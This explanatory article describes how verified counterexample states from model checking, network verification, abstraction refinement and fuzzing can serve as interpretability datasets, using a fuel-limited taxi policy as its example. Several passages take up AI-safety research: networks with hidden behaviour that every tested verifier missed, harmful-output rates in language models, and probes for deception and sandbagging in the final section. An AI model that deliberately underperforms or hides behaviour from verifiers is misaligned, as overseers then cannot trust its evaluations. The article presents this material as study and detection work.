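# Using verified counterexample states as datasets for probing and patching neural networks

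## What are counterexample states, and why use them to study a network's internals?

A counterexample state is an input or situation in which a neural network violates a stated requirement. Engineers collect these states to find and repair faults. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computations inside a trained network, mostly start instead from sentences in a standard corpus, prompts that fit a template, or states that a system passes through in ordinary use. Counterexamples could be more useful to them than these data because they let researchers study the network as it fails. But failures are unusual, so findings from them may not hold in other states, which could make counterexamples less useful.

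### A taxi that must not run out of fuel

A small example can introduce most of the vocabulary. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool for checking policies, which are rules a system uses to pick an action in each situation. One of its test environments was a taxi that has to bring customers to their destinations without running out of fuel. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) used the taxi again, on a five-by-five grid. Every action outside the gas station uses one unit of fuel, leaving the station refills the tank to ten units, and the first job alone uses up a full tank. The policy is a neural network with ten inputs (among them the fuel level and whether a passenger is on board), two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and six outputs, one per action. The taxi takes the action with the largest output. A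 large language model wrote the weights of the paper's networks out as numbers, without any training, which is unusual, but the result is still an ordinary network.

A specification is a precise requirement on behaviour. The simplest one for the taxi is that the tank never runs empty. Gross also checked a stricter rule about a fuel reserve, here in the notation of probabilistic model checking:

P≥1 ( ¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2 )

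The U stands for "until". With probability 1, the taxi must finish two jobs and, until it does, never have fewer than four units of fuel while carrying a passenger. Before the second job is done, a state with a passenger on board and three units of fuel left is a failing state, while the same state with nine units left is a passing state.

A policy can go wrong before it breaks the rule. Suppose a taxi is carrying a passenger, has five units of fuel, and is three moves from both the gas station and the passenger's destination. It hasn't broken the rule yet, but after two more moves it will have three units left with the passenger still on board. A step on a path that leads to a failure therefore also counts as a counterexample state, and the earlier step may be more useful for understanding why the policy failed.

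A counterexample is verified if someone has checked it against the specification, either by exact analysis or by replaying it on the real model. Judging that the state looks dangerous is not enough. A policy can also have no counterexample to a given specification. For example, Gross and colleagues computed a probability of exactly 0 that the tank ever runs dry under one trained taxi policy.

### The same taxi, seen from inside

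Gross describes a way to build exact rules out of neurons that output either zero or a positive number. A made-up fragment of a taxi-driving network, built along similar lines, shows what interpretability researchers look for. Neuron A computes max(0, fuel − 6) and neuron B computes max(0, fuel − 7). These outputs are activations, the values of a network's internal units on a given input. With nine units of fuel, A is 3 and B is 2, and with five units, both are 0. A − B is 1 when the tank holds at least seven units and 0 otherwise. Neuron C, in the next layer, computes max(0, passenger − A + B), where "passenger" is 1 if somebody is on board and 0 otherwise. C is 1 only when the taxi carries a passenger on fewer than seven units of fuel, and a large weight from C to the right output then turns the taxi towards the gas station.

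*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it. In the fragment, the direction "A minus B" is a feature for "enough fuel" that spans two neurons. Larger networks use the same neurons to represent many concepts, so researchers train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a short list of active features. For the taxi, a sparse autoencoder might turn 32 activations into a hundred candidate features, of which only "passenger on board" and "fuel low" are active in a given state.

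A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. Given enough examples of full and nearly empty tanks, a probe on the taxi's first layer would learn something like A − B. This would show that the layer contains information about the fuel level, but not that the taxi acts on it.

Activation patching tests whether it does. The procedure, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), is to run the network on one input and save its activations, then run it on a second, similar input while overwriting some activations with the saved ones, and see how the output changes. Suppose the saved run has nine units of fuel and the second has five, both with a passenger. Copying the saved values of A and B into the second run (3 and 2 in place of 0 and 0) drops C from 1 to 0, and the taxi drives on when it should turn back.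 This shows that A and B carry the fuel information this decision depends on.

A, B and C and the connections between them form a circuit, a subset of the network's components proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. Gross suggests testing such a proposal by disabling a neuron that supposedly sends the taxi to the gas station, then running the model checker again. If the fuel-reserve rule now fails, the neuron was responsible for the network following it.

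### The argument for counterexample data

Neuron C outputs 0 in every state with seven or more units of fuel, so we can't learn what C does from a dataset of only such states, however large it is. The same is true of any mechanism that matters only close to a failure if the dataset has no states near one. How often ordinary data have this gap depends on how rare the failures are.

If a fraction p of all states fail, the probability that n independent samples contain no failing state is (1 − p)^n. If one state in 1,000 fails, a sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no failures. A 95% chance of finding at least one takes roughly 3,000 samples. One failure is of little use for training a probe, and collecting 200 would take about 200,000 samples.

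Measured failure rates vary widely, so the rarity argument is much stronger for some agents than for others. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, counted how many episodes it took to find a single failure. For a simulated racing car, the median was 1,000 episodes with random starting conditions and 5 with a search for conditions likely to cause failure. For a simulated humanoid that has to stay upright, the figures were 110,000 and 33. At that rate, finding 200 humanoid failures at random would take about 22 million episodes, while the agent's entire training took 300,000. But Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report failures in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random configurations for three agents they had picked for being fairly robust. A thousand random runs of the weakest, a driving agent, would yield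 about 72 failures, which is enough to start work without a search.

Failures in language models can also be rare in another way, because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that small evaluations can miss risks that appear only over billions of requests. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 answers, the prompt alone is hardly a failing state, so interpretability researchers also need to record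 the sampled answer.

Even when ordinary data contain the failures, averages can hide them. In one of Gross's runs, a taxi network picked an optimal action in only 37.9% of states and still met the fuel-reserve rule with probability 1. The language model then edited the weights to fix the wrong choices. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the rule fell to 0. This is possible because accuracy counts every state in the dataset, including those the taxi never visits. The trained policy in *COOL-MC* reached only 252 of 8,576 possible states, under 3%. A policy can therefore be wrong in nearly all the states it never reaches without harm, but fail because of a few wrong choices along its actual route.

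The other advantage is that a fixed rule can label the states. Checking whether a passenger is on board with fewer than four units of fuel only requires comparing numbers, so no person has to judge the state. Angell and colleagues had no such rule for harmful text, so they used a second model to score each answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A probe trained on labels like these may learn the second model's scoring biases as well as harmfulness.

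Human judgement still determines what counts as a failure, because a person writes the specification. Two of the six taxi networks that Gross checked completed two jobs with probability 1 but a third job with probability 0, so they had no failing states under the two-job specification.

Four families of methods look for failures directly instead of waiting for them:

- Model checking explores a formal model of the system, as *COOL-MC* does for the taxi, and decides whether the specification holds.
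- Network verification decides whether any input in a whole region leads to a forbidden output; if one does, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe, the verifier can return it as a counterexample.
- Fuzzing mutates inputs over and over and keeps those that bring the system closer to failure or to new behaviour.
- Adversarial search steers towards the inputs on which failure looks most likely, as Uesato and colleagues did.

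### The argument against

An interpretability result is specific to the inputs used to compute it. Heimersheim and Nanda state that activation patching gives no evidence about behaviour outside the prompt distributions used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes patching as a test of whether an internal variable matters "on a specified distribution". The choice of inputs matters even more in research on circuits. Barez and colleagues note that in much of this work a dataset of queries defines the capability under study, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. Changing the queries therefore also changes what the circuit is supposed to explain.

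Failures found by a search can share features that have nothing to do with why they fail. Under the fuel-reserve rule, every state that breaks the reserve has a passenger on board. Suppose that only half of the passing states do. A probe that detects only whether a passenger is on board would then have an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random failing state above a random passing one, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe would look like a moderately good failure detector even though it detects nothing about fuel.

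The search method also affects which failures are found. Kang and colleagues found that the fuzzer that produced the most crashes produced less varied ones than a fuzzer built for exploration, so two teams using different fuzzers on the same agent could reach different conclusions about how it fails. Some of the failures found are not the network's fault. A random road layout may be impossible for any driver, so Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a separate, more robust policy completed the same task. For policies with a memory, *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most internal states drawn at random match no history that could occur, and that feeding them to the policy produces spurious failures.

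Whether counterexamples are useful data depends on the research question. Studying why the taxi strands its passengers requires states in which it does so, but a dataset of states with near-empty tanks is a poor basis for studying how the taxi normally finds its way. The choice of data is harder when researchers hope that a probe or feature found in one kind of data will also work on the other, which only experiments can establish.

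### Counterexamples to a model and counterexamples to an explanation

The word "counterexample" has two easily confused uses in this field. So far it has meant a state in which the model's behaviour violates a specification, such as one where the taxi has a passenger and three units of fuel. Researchers can collect such states as data to train a probe, supply the runs for activation patching, or look for features.

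A counterexample can also refute an explanation of the network's behavior. Suppose a researcher claims that neurons A, B and C account for every decision to turn back for fuel. A state in which the full network turns back, but those three neurons alone don't produce that decision, is a counterexample to the claim. The taxi may be behaving correctly in that state, but the researcher's explanation is wrong, and the state can be used to test or correct it.

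Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this second use an exact form. They hold everything outside the circuit at constant values and require that, for every input z in a continuous region, the circuit's output f_C(z) stay within a tolerance δ of the full model's output f_G(z):

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

A network verifier then determines whether the inequality holds throughout the region. An input that violates it is a counterexample to the circuit even if the model's answer is correct, because the check doesn't use a specification of good behaviour.

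*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) is a close precedent for using counterexamples as data. It uses a model checker to collect the taxi states that belong to each of two properties, 12 states for finishing one job and 206 for finishing two, and compares how the neurons fire together on each set. The labels come from the checker, as they would for counterexamples. But the policy satisfied both properties, so both sets contain only states from successful behaviour.

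## How are counterexample states found, and what does verification guarantee?

A model checker like the one that sorted Gross and Spieker's taxi states can also supply failing states if the policy breaks its specification. Network verifiers, abstraction refinement, fuzzers and adversarial searches find failures too, but they don't all return the same kind of state. A network verifier may return an input that the system never meets in use. A fuzzer returns failures that happened in a simulator, but it can't show that there are no others. The conclusions a researcher can draw from a probe or a patching experiment depend on which method supplied the states.

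### Model checking a trained policy

Probabilistic model checking needs a formal model of the environment, a trained policy and a formula to check. The environment model is a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) describes the procedure for policies that pick their actions at random with fixed probabilities.

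The program starts in the initial state and queries the network for its action probabilities there. It keeps every action with a probability above zero, adds the states to which those actions can lead, and repeats this until no new states turn up. It never builds the states that only other policies would reach. Then it combines the randomness of the policy with that of the environment:

P(s → s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′)

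Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to s′. In Gross and Spieker's example, the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from position A to position B with probability 0.2, so the chance of moving from A to B this way is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Once the program has done this for every state, no choices remain and the result is a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities of leading to the others. A model checker such as Storm can then compute how likely the chain is to reach a failure.

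The formula comes from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), the notation of the fuel-reserve rule. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, write safety requirements in this form:

P≤λ [ F unsafe ]

The formula means that the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state is at most λ. For the taxi, an unsafe state could be one with an empty tank, and λ could be 0.05.

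A single path is usually not enough to show that a policy breaks such a rule. Suppose the taxi can run out of fuel along a hundred different routes, each with a probability of 0.001. The total probability is 0.1, twice the limit, and it takes 51 of these routes to prove the violation. Ji and Filieri therefore define a counterexample as a minimal sub-model, the smallest part of the model that contains the violation. They find it by solving an optimisation problem that selects as few transitions as possible. However, one possible path to a failing state is enough to refute a rule that tolerates no failures, such as the fuel-reserve rule, which must hold with probability 1.

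Many states in a sub-model also lie on successful runs, so under a probabilistic rule, whether a state counts as failing is a matter of degree. The model checker can compute each state's probability of ending in failure. A researcher labelling states can use that probability as the label or choose a cut-off to separate failing states from passing ones.

A counterexample also depends on how the policy turns its outputs into actions. Gross and Spieker tested a policy on a game in which a player climbs a wall while objects fall. When the policy always took its most likely action, the checker built 8,192 states and computed a collision probability of 0. When the same policy sampled its actions, the checker built 40,960 states and the probability was 1.

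The method works for a network of any size because the program queries the network without analysing its weights. The policy must have no memory, though, and the states and actions must be discrete. In practice, the number of reachable states and transitions limits the method. The 40,960-state chain took about 22 minutes, and so did a chain with 15,625 states but almost 900,000 transitions. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the environment model. If that model has the wrong fuel consumption, the result may not hold for the actual taxi.

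### Verifying the network alone

A network verifier leaves out the environment and examines the network's response to a whole region of inputs. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, state the problem as

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x))

A verifier checks whether the network's output N(x) satisfies condition Q for every input x that satisfies condition P. It searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. In a common version of the problem, P requires every pixel of x to be within ε of the same pixel in a given image, and Q requires the network to assign x to the same class as that image.

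One method uses a constraint solver. A neuron that computes max(0, z) is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z, and both cases are linear, so a solver can work through the combinations of neurons that are on and off. With n such neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, so the computation needed grows quickly. Branch-and-bound can settle many combinations at once by computing limits on the network's output over the whole region. It splits the region into smaller parts only if those limits are too loose to give an answer.

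The made-up taxi network has two neurons, A = max(0, fuel − 6) and B = max(0, fuel − 7). Suppose a verifier has to check whether A − B can be negative when fuel is between 0 and 10. A lies between 0 and 4 and B between 0 and 3, so a crude estimate puts A − B between −3 and 4, which doesn't rule out a negative value. The verifier then splits the range at 7. At or below 7, B is 0 and A is at least 0, so A − B can't be negative. Above 7, both neurons are on and the difference is (fuel − 6) − (fuel − 7) = 1. This proves that A − B is never negative anywhere in the range.

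Now suppose we check whether A − B is always exactly 0 or 1. The verifier can return fuel = 6.5 as a counterexample, since A is then 0.5 and B is 0. The network does violate the property at this input, but the taxi's fuel level is always a whole number, so the input never occurs. A tighter input condition would exclude it, but for a more complicated system it may not be possible to specify exactly which inputs can occur.

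*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes has to answer "unknown".

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, gives an idea of what they can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 3,618 problems in 30 sets. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters, and the largest, an image classifier, had 138 million. The year before, 8 teams worked on 25 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

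The 138-million-parameter classifier makes the field look further along than it is, because some of its problems change only a single pixel. The vision transformers were shrunk to two or three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. A sentence classifier in the competition has about 4,000 parameters, so these results are a long way from verifying a large language model.

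The competition's problems are also a poor source of ready-made counterexamples. The vision-transformer set excludes every image for which a gradient search found a violation, because its designers wanted problems that were hard to decide. In a set for another image classifier, such images make up only about 18% of the problems and were kept to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof.

### Abstraction refinement

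Checking a policy's decisions one at a time doesn't show whether a sequence of them leads to a failure. Bounded model checking puts the whole sequence into one constraint problem, with a copy of the network for each step, so the problem soon becomes too large to solve. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) avoids this by grouping states and splitting the groups only where necessary.

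The groups come from predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the state, such as "is fuel at least 4?". All states with the same answers form one abstract state. One abstract state leads to another if at least one real state in the first leads to a real state in the second. The abstract system therefore contains every path of the real system, plus some that the real system lacks. If no abstract path reaches an unsafe state, the real system is safe. An abstract path that does reach one may be spurious, meaning no real path corresponds to it.

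Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, apply this to neural policies. Their version, policy predicate abstraction, includes only the transitions that the policy would take. It runs in a loop:

1. Build the abstract system and search it for a path from a starting state to an unsafe one. If there is none, the policy is safe.
2. Look for a sequence of real states that follows the same actions. If there is none, the path is spurious, so add predicates and return to step 1.
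3. Run the network on each state of the real sequence. If it picks the required action every time, the sequence is a counterexample. If not, add predicates and return to step 1.

In the taxi example, the abstract system does not distinguish a full tank from a four-unit tank, because the answer to "is fuel at least 4?" is yes for both. One move takes the four-unit tank below four units, so the abstract system contains a one-move path from a full tank to a failure. A real taxi with a full tank of ten units has nine left after one move, so step 2 rejects the path. The refinement adds the question "is fuel at least 5?", because a taxi needs at least five units before a move to have at least four after it.

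Step 3 handles spurious paths caused by the network's own decisions. Suppose an abstract path requires the taxi to drive on with a passenger, and the real sequence reaches that point with six units of fuel. The road ahead is open, but the network turns back to refuel. The abstract system allowed the step only because the same abstract state includes a taxi with eight units, which does drive on. Vinzent and colleagues separate the two states with a new predicate, in this case "is fuel below 8?". The network changes its decision at seven, so the predicate only approximates the decision boundary, and getting closer may take more rounds.

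Each of these refinements yields a pair of states that have the same value for every current predicate, but the network acts differently in each state. Activation patching needs pairs much like this, although the two states may still differ in ways the predicates don't cover.

Given enough time, the loop always ends, because there are finitely many states and every round separates at least two that were grouped together. In practice it often runs out of time. Vinzent and colleagues tried it on 27 small policies for stacking blocks, sliding tiles and driving a delivery truck, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Within 12 hours per policy, their best version proved 14 safe, found a real path to failure in 6 and left 7 undecided. It ran into difficulty at around 80 predicates. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv proved none of the policies safe, but it found the failure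 faster in three of the six unsafe ones. Tools built for networks therefore had their clearest advantage in proving safety, which a researcher who only wants failing states may not need.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method to environments with chance, where a counterexample again needs a whole set of paths. Such a set can be spurious even if every path in it is real, because the probabilities of paths that begin in different starting states can't be added together. The method completed its analysis for 16 of 32 policies, and for one of them it placed the worst-case probability of failure between 0.37 and 0.41. In 8 of the 32 cases, the set under consideration grew beyond 10,000 paths. Standard probabilistic model checkers, which received the network as part of the model instead of querying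 it, solved only one case.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer looks for failures by running the system repeatedly, but it provides no proofs. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022) built *MDPFuzz*, a fuzzer for policies that uses only the states and rewards, not the network's internals. They tested it on two driving agents, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a group of cooperating agents and a simulated two-legged walker.

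MDPFuzz changes only the starting state of a run, such as the positions of the other cars, because changing the scene partway through could create an impossible sequence of events. Pang and colleagues also tried overriding a driving agent's decisions and found that this rarely caused a crash. When they forced the steering hard to one side in 1% of the frames, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. Even when they forced it in half the frames, only 11.5% of runs ended in one.

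The search works as follows:

1. Sample starting states at random and estimate how sensitive the policy is to small changes in each. The sensitivity is |r − r′| / ‖Δ‖, where r is the total reward from the original state and r′ is the total reward after a small random change Δ.
2. Pick a starting state with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, add a little random noise, and check that the result is a valid situation.
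3. Run the policy. If it crashes, save the new starting state as a failure.
4. If it doesn't crash, keep the new starting state for further mutation if the total reward was lower than before the change, or if the run was unlike earlier runs. Then return to step 2.

To decide whether a run is unlike earlier ones, MDPFuzz keeps a statistical model of the states and transitions seen so far and uses it to estimate the run's probability density:

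p = p(s₀) · ∏ₜ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

MDPFuzz counts a run as new if its density is below a fixed threshold. It can calculate this density as a product because each state depends only on the one before it. The calculation takes 0.25 seconds no matter how many runs MDPFuzz has seen, whereas comparing a new run with 1,000 stored ones takes 54 seconds.

The fuzzer ran for 12 hours on each of the five models and found 598 crashing runs in total, with more than 80 for each model. It found 164 for one of the driving agents, which had crashed only once in two hours of random sampling beforehand. Pang and colleagues count a crash as a fault in the policy only if an optimal policy could have avoided it. They also report that the crash states produce distinct activation patterns.

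### Adversarial search

Adversarial search treats the hunt for a failure as an optimisation problem. For a classifier, let the margin m(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so that a negative margin is a failure. The usual gradient method, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

x ← Π( x − η · sign(∇m(x)) )

This moves every input value by a small amount η in the direction that lowers the margin. Π then moves the input back into the permitted region if the step took it outside. Because the method takes little compute, many verifiers try it first and attempt a proof only if it finds no counterexample. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, consists of little more than these two stages.

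A failed gradient search doesn't show that the network is safe. The competition's vision-transformer problems use the images for which a search of 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points found no counterexample. These images were included because nobody yet knew whether they had one.

Gradients are also harder to use for a policy, because with many simulators the search can't calculate how a change in the starting state affects the outcome many steps later. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. SobolBox, another competition entry, spreads test inputs evenly over the permitted region and then searches near the ones with the most extreme outputs.

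### Counterexamples that vanish on replay

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In an example from Szász and colleagues, using double-precision arithmetic with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1. The order of additions can vary between machines, and even between runs on the same machine, so a proof about the exact network may not hold for the one that runs. Szász and colleagues also built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular precision or order of operations, and every verifier they tested missed it.

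These were deliberate attacks, whereas in an ordinary network rounding mainly matters for inputs so close to a decision boundary that a tiny difference changes the answer. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the specification within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers replayed every counterexample in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and required an exact violation. A tool still received its points if the input was valid but the output violated the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but the result didn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the status of such borderline cases can still change with the software.

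Another approach is to verify the program that actually runs, because the usual formats for exchanging networks hide details such as number types and optimisations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines this approach. Earlier attempts to apply software verifiers to network code had mixed results.

Researchers building an interpretability dataset can avoid mislabeling counterexamples by replaying each one with the same software, hardware and numerical precision they will use to record the activations. A state that fails in 32-bit arithmetic may pass in 16-bit arithmetic.

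Replaying a counterexample also removes the need to trust the tool that found it. In the 2026 competition, a late bug in one tool, Agate, produced invalid counterexamples, and the organisers' check could reject them even if the organisers didn't know about the bug. The coding agent Claude Code wrote the second-placed tool, vibecheck, over two months, and each of its counterexamples can still be checked with a single run of the network. A proof that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, because it depends on the verifier's code and arithmetic.

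### Comparing the guarantees

The table assumes that the researcher has replayed each failure on the real network.

| Method | Is the violation real? | Can the state occur in use? | Does it find every failure? | Is the state likely? | How large a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking | Yes, if the environment model is right | Yes, if the environment model is right | Yes, it can list every reachable failing state | It computes the exact probability | Any memoryless network; about 41,000 discrete states in Gross and Spieker's tests |
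| Network verification | Yes | Unknown | Usually returns one input, or a proof that there are none | Unknown | Up to 138 million parameters, for small input regions |
| Abstraction refinement | Yes, if the environment model is right | Yes, from a permitted starting state | Returns one path or set of paths, or a proof that there are none | Only the probabilistic version gives bounds | Two hidden layers of up to 64 neurons |
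| Fuzzing | Yes, in the simulator | Yes, if the starting state is realistic | No | Unknown | Any system that runs fast enough in simulation |
| Adversarial search | Yes | Only if it searches over realistic starting states | No | Unknown | Any network that runs fast enough for repeated queries |

Probabilistic model checking performs best on almost every criterion, but it only works for systems small enough to list every state. For larger systems, researchers have to choose between a fuzzer, which finds failures in complete runs, and a network verifier, which can prove that a region contains no failures but cannot prove that the counterexamples it finds ever occur.

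### What each search tends to return

Even if every state in a dataset is a real failure, the search may have favoured some kinds of failure over others. Bounded model checking tries short sequences before long ones, so the first failure it finds is one of the shortest. In the 2023 experiments by Vinzent and colleagues, the six paths to failure had 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 steps, and the nuXmv methods that found failures returned paths of the same lengths. If a taxi policy could fail in two moves, such a dataset would miss a failure in which a wrong turn strands the passenger eight moves later. Probabilistic methods have a related bias. The 2026 method adds paths in order of decreasing probability, so rare kinds of failure come last or not at all. Ji and Filieri's minimal sub-models leave out any transition that isn't needed to prove the violation.

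Network verifiers and gradient searches often return points near a decision boundary. If the task is to find a misclassified image within ε of a correctly classified one, every counterexample is by definition within ε of the boundary. A gradient search that stops at the first failure has usually only just crossed it. Yang and colleagues look for such points deliberately, using a tool that repeatedly adjusts a number in the specification until it finds the value at which the verifier's answer changes from "proven" to "falsified". This helps measure how close a policy is to breaking a rule, but a probe trained only on near misses and narrow failures may not recognise a severe failure.

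Fuzzers tend to return clusters of similar failures. MDPFuzz adds only a little noise to each starting state, and sensitive states stay in the pool, so the search can pick them many times. It tests for new behaviour only in runs that don't crash, so every crash goes into the results, however similar to an earlier one. The 598 crashing runs could therefore come from far fewer distinct situations. If near-copies end up in both a probe's training and test data, its accuracy will look better than it is.

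Some methods are designed to collect more varied failures. After finding one counterexample, Ji and Filieri add a "blocking clause", which prevents the optimiser from using one or more of the same state-action pairs, and solve the problem again. The next counterexample is guaranteed to be different, but it may have the same cause. For example, if the taxi runs out of fuel on one street, blocking that street may only produce the same mistake on the next one.

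Sometimes it is possible to find every failure, which removes the need for a varied sample. NNV, another tool in the 2026 competition, can construct the complete set of violating inputs for a network when an exact analysis is feasible. A researcher can then sample from the whole set instead of using the first point a solver returns, although the set may still include inputs that never occur in use. Model checking also avoids that problem if the system is small. The trained taxi policy in *COOL-MC* reached only 252 states, few enough for a program to check all of them and for a researcher to record the network's activations in each.

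## How far do interpretability findings depend on the dataset?

When a system has too many states to check them all, researchers must use a sample, and the sample affects what they find. Most of the evidence for this comes from language models and ordinary datasets, so the problem isn't specific to counterexamples.

### One neuron, three apparent meanings

A common way to interpret a neuron is to run a large dataset through the network, list the inputs that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the pattern found this way can depend on the dataset. BERT is an early language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers. The researchers gave the same unmodified model 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering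 dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels.

On the Quora questions, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. On the novels, its top sentences described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or briefcase. Any one of these sets of sentences alone would have suggested a clear but misleading interpretation.

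Other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained a neuron's top examples or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. But the annotators also both found a pattern in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions in activation space, which there is no particular reason to expect the network to use. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept.

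Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the layout of BERT's activation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. The four corpora also occupy separate regions, so the same direction ends in a different neighbourhood for each corpus. Many of the top examples were also outliers. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others supplied 48% of the top activations, although the illusion persisted without these sentences.

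The study distinguishes two kinds of concept direction. A concept becomes more common along a global direction from any starting point in activation space, but along a dataset-level direction only within the region that one dataset occupies. The researchers sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups and counted a given word in each group. Depending on the corpus, the count rose or fell at every step for 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs. It did so in all four corpora for only 1.9% of them. Five counts in random order would show such a trend 1.7% of the time (2 of 120 orderings) in one corpus, and almost never in all four. Global directions therefore exist, but most trends found in one corpus don't appear in all the others. A feature found only among failing states could likewise be limited to those states.

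This result is old and concerns one small model, mostly its last layer. Later researchers have used more varied text. For *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) drew 10,000 prompts from The Pile, which includes code, books and academic writing. They studied neurons that promote a particular next word, and the attention heads (components that move information between words) that activate those neurons. One head activated the neuron for "number" in phrases about rankings, such as "number one", while another did so in phrases such as "passport number". A corpus of music charts might have revealed only the first head.

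Many researchers now study directions in activation space instead of single neurons. This doesn't avoid the problem, since the illusion was just as common for random directions. A later section covers the training data of sparse autoencoders, which produce many of these directions.

### Moving a probe to new data

The taxi network shows how a probe can depend on its training data. Neuron C is active only when a passenger is on board and the tank is low. If every training state has a passenger on board, a probe that reads C separates low tanks from high ones perfectly. Without a passenger, C is always 0, so the same probe has an AUROC of 0.5. Adding more training states with a passenger on board would not reveal the problem.

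*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) works out the condition for transfer in a simple case. Suppose a network sees squares and circles, some red and some blue. Let u_red be the mean activation for red squares minus the mean for red circles, and define u_blue in the same way. A probe trained on the red shapes uses the direction w = u_red / ‖u_red‖. On the blue shapes, the gap between its average scores for squares and circles is

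w · u_blue = α ‖u_blue‖

where α is the cosine of the angle between u_red and u_blue. If α is 1, the two colours share one shape direction and the probe transfers fully. If α is 0, blue squares and blue circles get the same average score. If α is negative, the probe ranks them the wrong way round.

Probes for deception in language models have transferred well to some datasets and poorly to others. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations in role-playing scenarios, then tested it on three other deception datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Probes trained on the target datasets themselves scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did contain the necessary information.

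Yoo and Skapars then looked for the part of the activations that transfers. They split the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and kept the top 100. On the two harder datasets, a probe trained only on role-play data, using a well-chosen set of 8 to 15 components, did nearly as well as probes trained on the target data. Its AUROC on sandbagging rose to 0.832. However, they chose the components using labels from the target datasets, so the result is an upper bound on what a researcher could achieve with unfamiliar data.

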